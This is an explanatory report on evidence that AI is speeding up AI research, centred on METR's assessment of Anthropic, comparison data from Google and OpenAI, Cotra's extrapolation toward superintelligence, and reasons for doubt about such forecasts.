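AI could also speed up capability growth, without faster growth in computing power, by helping researchers find better methods. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models have probably improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

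The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists the estimates reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
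| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgment, though METR was not hoping to confirm a prediction of rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

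A single large model might also account for much of the jump. Mowshowitz says one could argue from public models alone that the pace had not changed, apart from a step up with Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview may have used an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case progress could slow again. But adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR, which saw Anthropic's data on training compute, is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

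METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes probably playing a larger part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the 1.4 estimate, that figure falls to 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's expected range.

Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was a speedup just below two, and it considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible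 that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its newest model, found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This does not contradict METR, since two companies can progress at different rates. Google's position may be changing. In late November its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

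Data from a third company, OpenAI, also suggest acceleration. In November it published the record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The data don't show whether AI assistance caused the faster fall, but they do undermine Ge and colleagues' argument that time horizons will level off because progress in base models already has.

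Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts just before that change, so the recent speedup at Anthropic is in addition to an earlier one that probably owed little to AI doing research.

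### Cotra's argument for superintelligence within a year

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding and argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The argument begins with the observation that a model's capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used to train it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve by more than twice its old rate for overall progress to double. The required factor is

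1 + 1/m,

where m is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. With m between one half and two thirds, the factor is 2.5 to 3, which matches Cotra's estimate. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers find better methods by having ideas and testing them, so they need both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in the form

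rate of improvement = constant × √(labor × experiment computing).

If computing for experiments grows no faster than before, the effective amount of labor has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find, as they did for chip makers under Moore's law. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary boost reaches about ten times after several months of faster progress, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

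Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is different from giving each researcher nine colleagues. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used much the same definition and called even a fourfold boost very unlikely at the time. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

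The estimate of ten depends heavily on weighting labor and experiments equally. For efficiency to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor would have to rise about sixfold with equal weights, 3.7-fold if labor has a weight of 0.7, and 21-fold if it has a weight of 0.3. These figures leave out the extra increase needed because ideas get harder to find.

The last step in Cotra's argument is that better AI will speed up research more, which will produce better AI sooner. The table uses a simplified calculation, not Cotra's own model, to show how much this step matters. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. The table gives the time five years' worth would take if the pace rose by a fixed proportion after each year's worth.

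| Change in pace after each year's worth of progress | Time for five years' worth |
|---|---|
| None | 30 months |
| 20% faster | 22 months |
| 50% faster | 16 months |
| Twice as fast | 12 months |

In the last row, each step takes half as long as the one before, so any number of them would fit into a year. METR compared only two periods, which is not enough to tell which row is right. No one knows how many years' worth of progress separates current models from superintelligence, either.

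### Reasons for doubt

The work AI cannot do may come to limit research. If AI left a fifth of a researcher's work unchanged, the researcher's output could rise at most fivefold, however fast AI did the rest. A tenfold boost requires AI to speed up at least nine tenths of the work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and says computing power may also become a tighter limit.

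*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding counts against an early halt, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and a bottleneck may become visible only after AI has taken over the surrounding work.

Naam doubts the forecasts because they rely on benchmarks, which favor tasks with clear right answers. He notes that AI's success at OpenAI and Google falls off at much shorter task lengths than on benchmarks. This objection is weaker against Cotra than against forecasts based on task length, since AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks under human direction. But METR's estimate for Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks. If progress on choosing research directions has not sped up, the acceleration may stop once well-specified work no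 longer limits research.

Some forecasters have nevertheless moved their dates much closer. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Previously, the earliest forecast among them gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's assessment, so their forecast is not independent of Cotra's. Mowshowitz reports that Todd used a different method, extending Anthropic's internal data on how much research AI does. Todd estimates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

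People who disagree about these dates may be disagreeing about facts that the companies already know, or about assumptions that nobody can yet check.

| Disagreement | Data or assumption | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How long a task AI can do in real research | Data | Success rates from every company, using the same definitions and excluding impossible tasks |
| Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed | Data | The redacted evidence, and index scores for the next few models |
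| How much of the speedup AI caused | Both | METR's redacted reasons, and records of how research teams work with and without agents |
| How far more labor can make up for scarce computing power | Assumption | Results from a company whose research labor grows much faster than its computing power |
| Whether each gain in ability brings a larger speedup | Assumption | Measurements of the speedup over several more generations of models |

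Naam has called on Anthropic and other companies to publish the data needed for the first two rows. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment.
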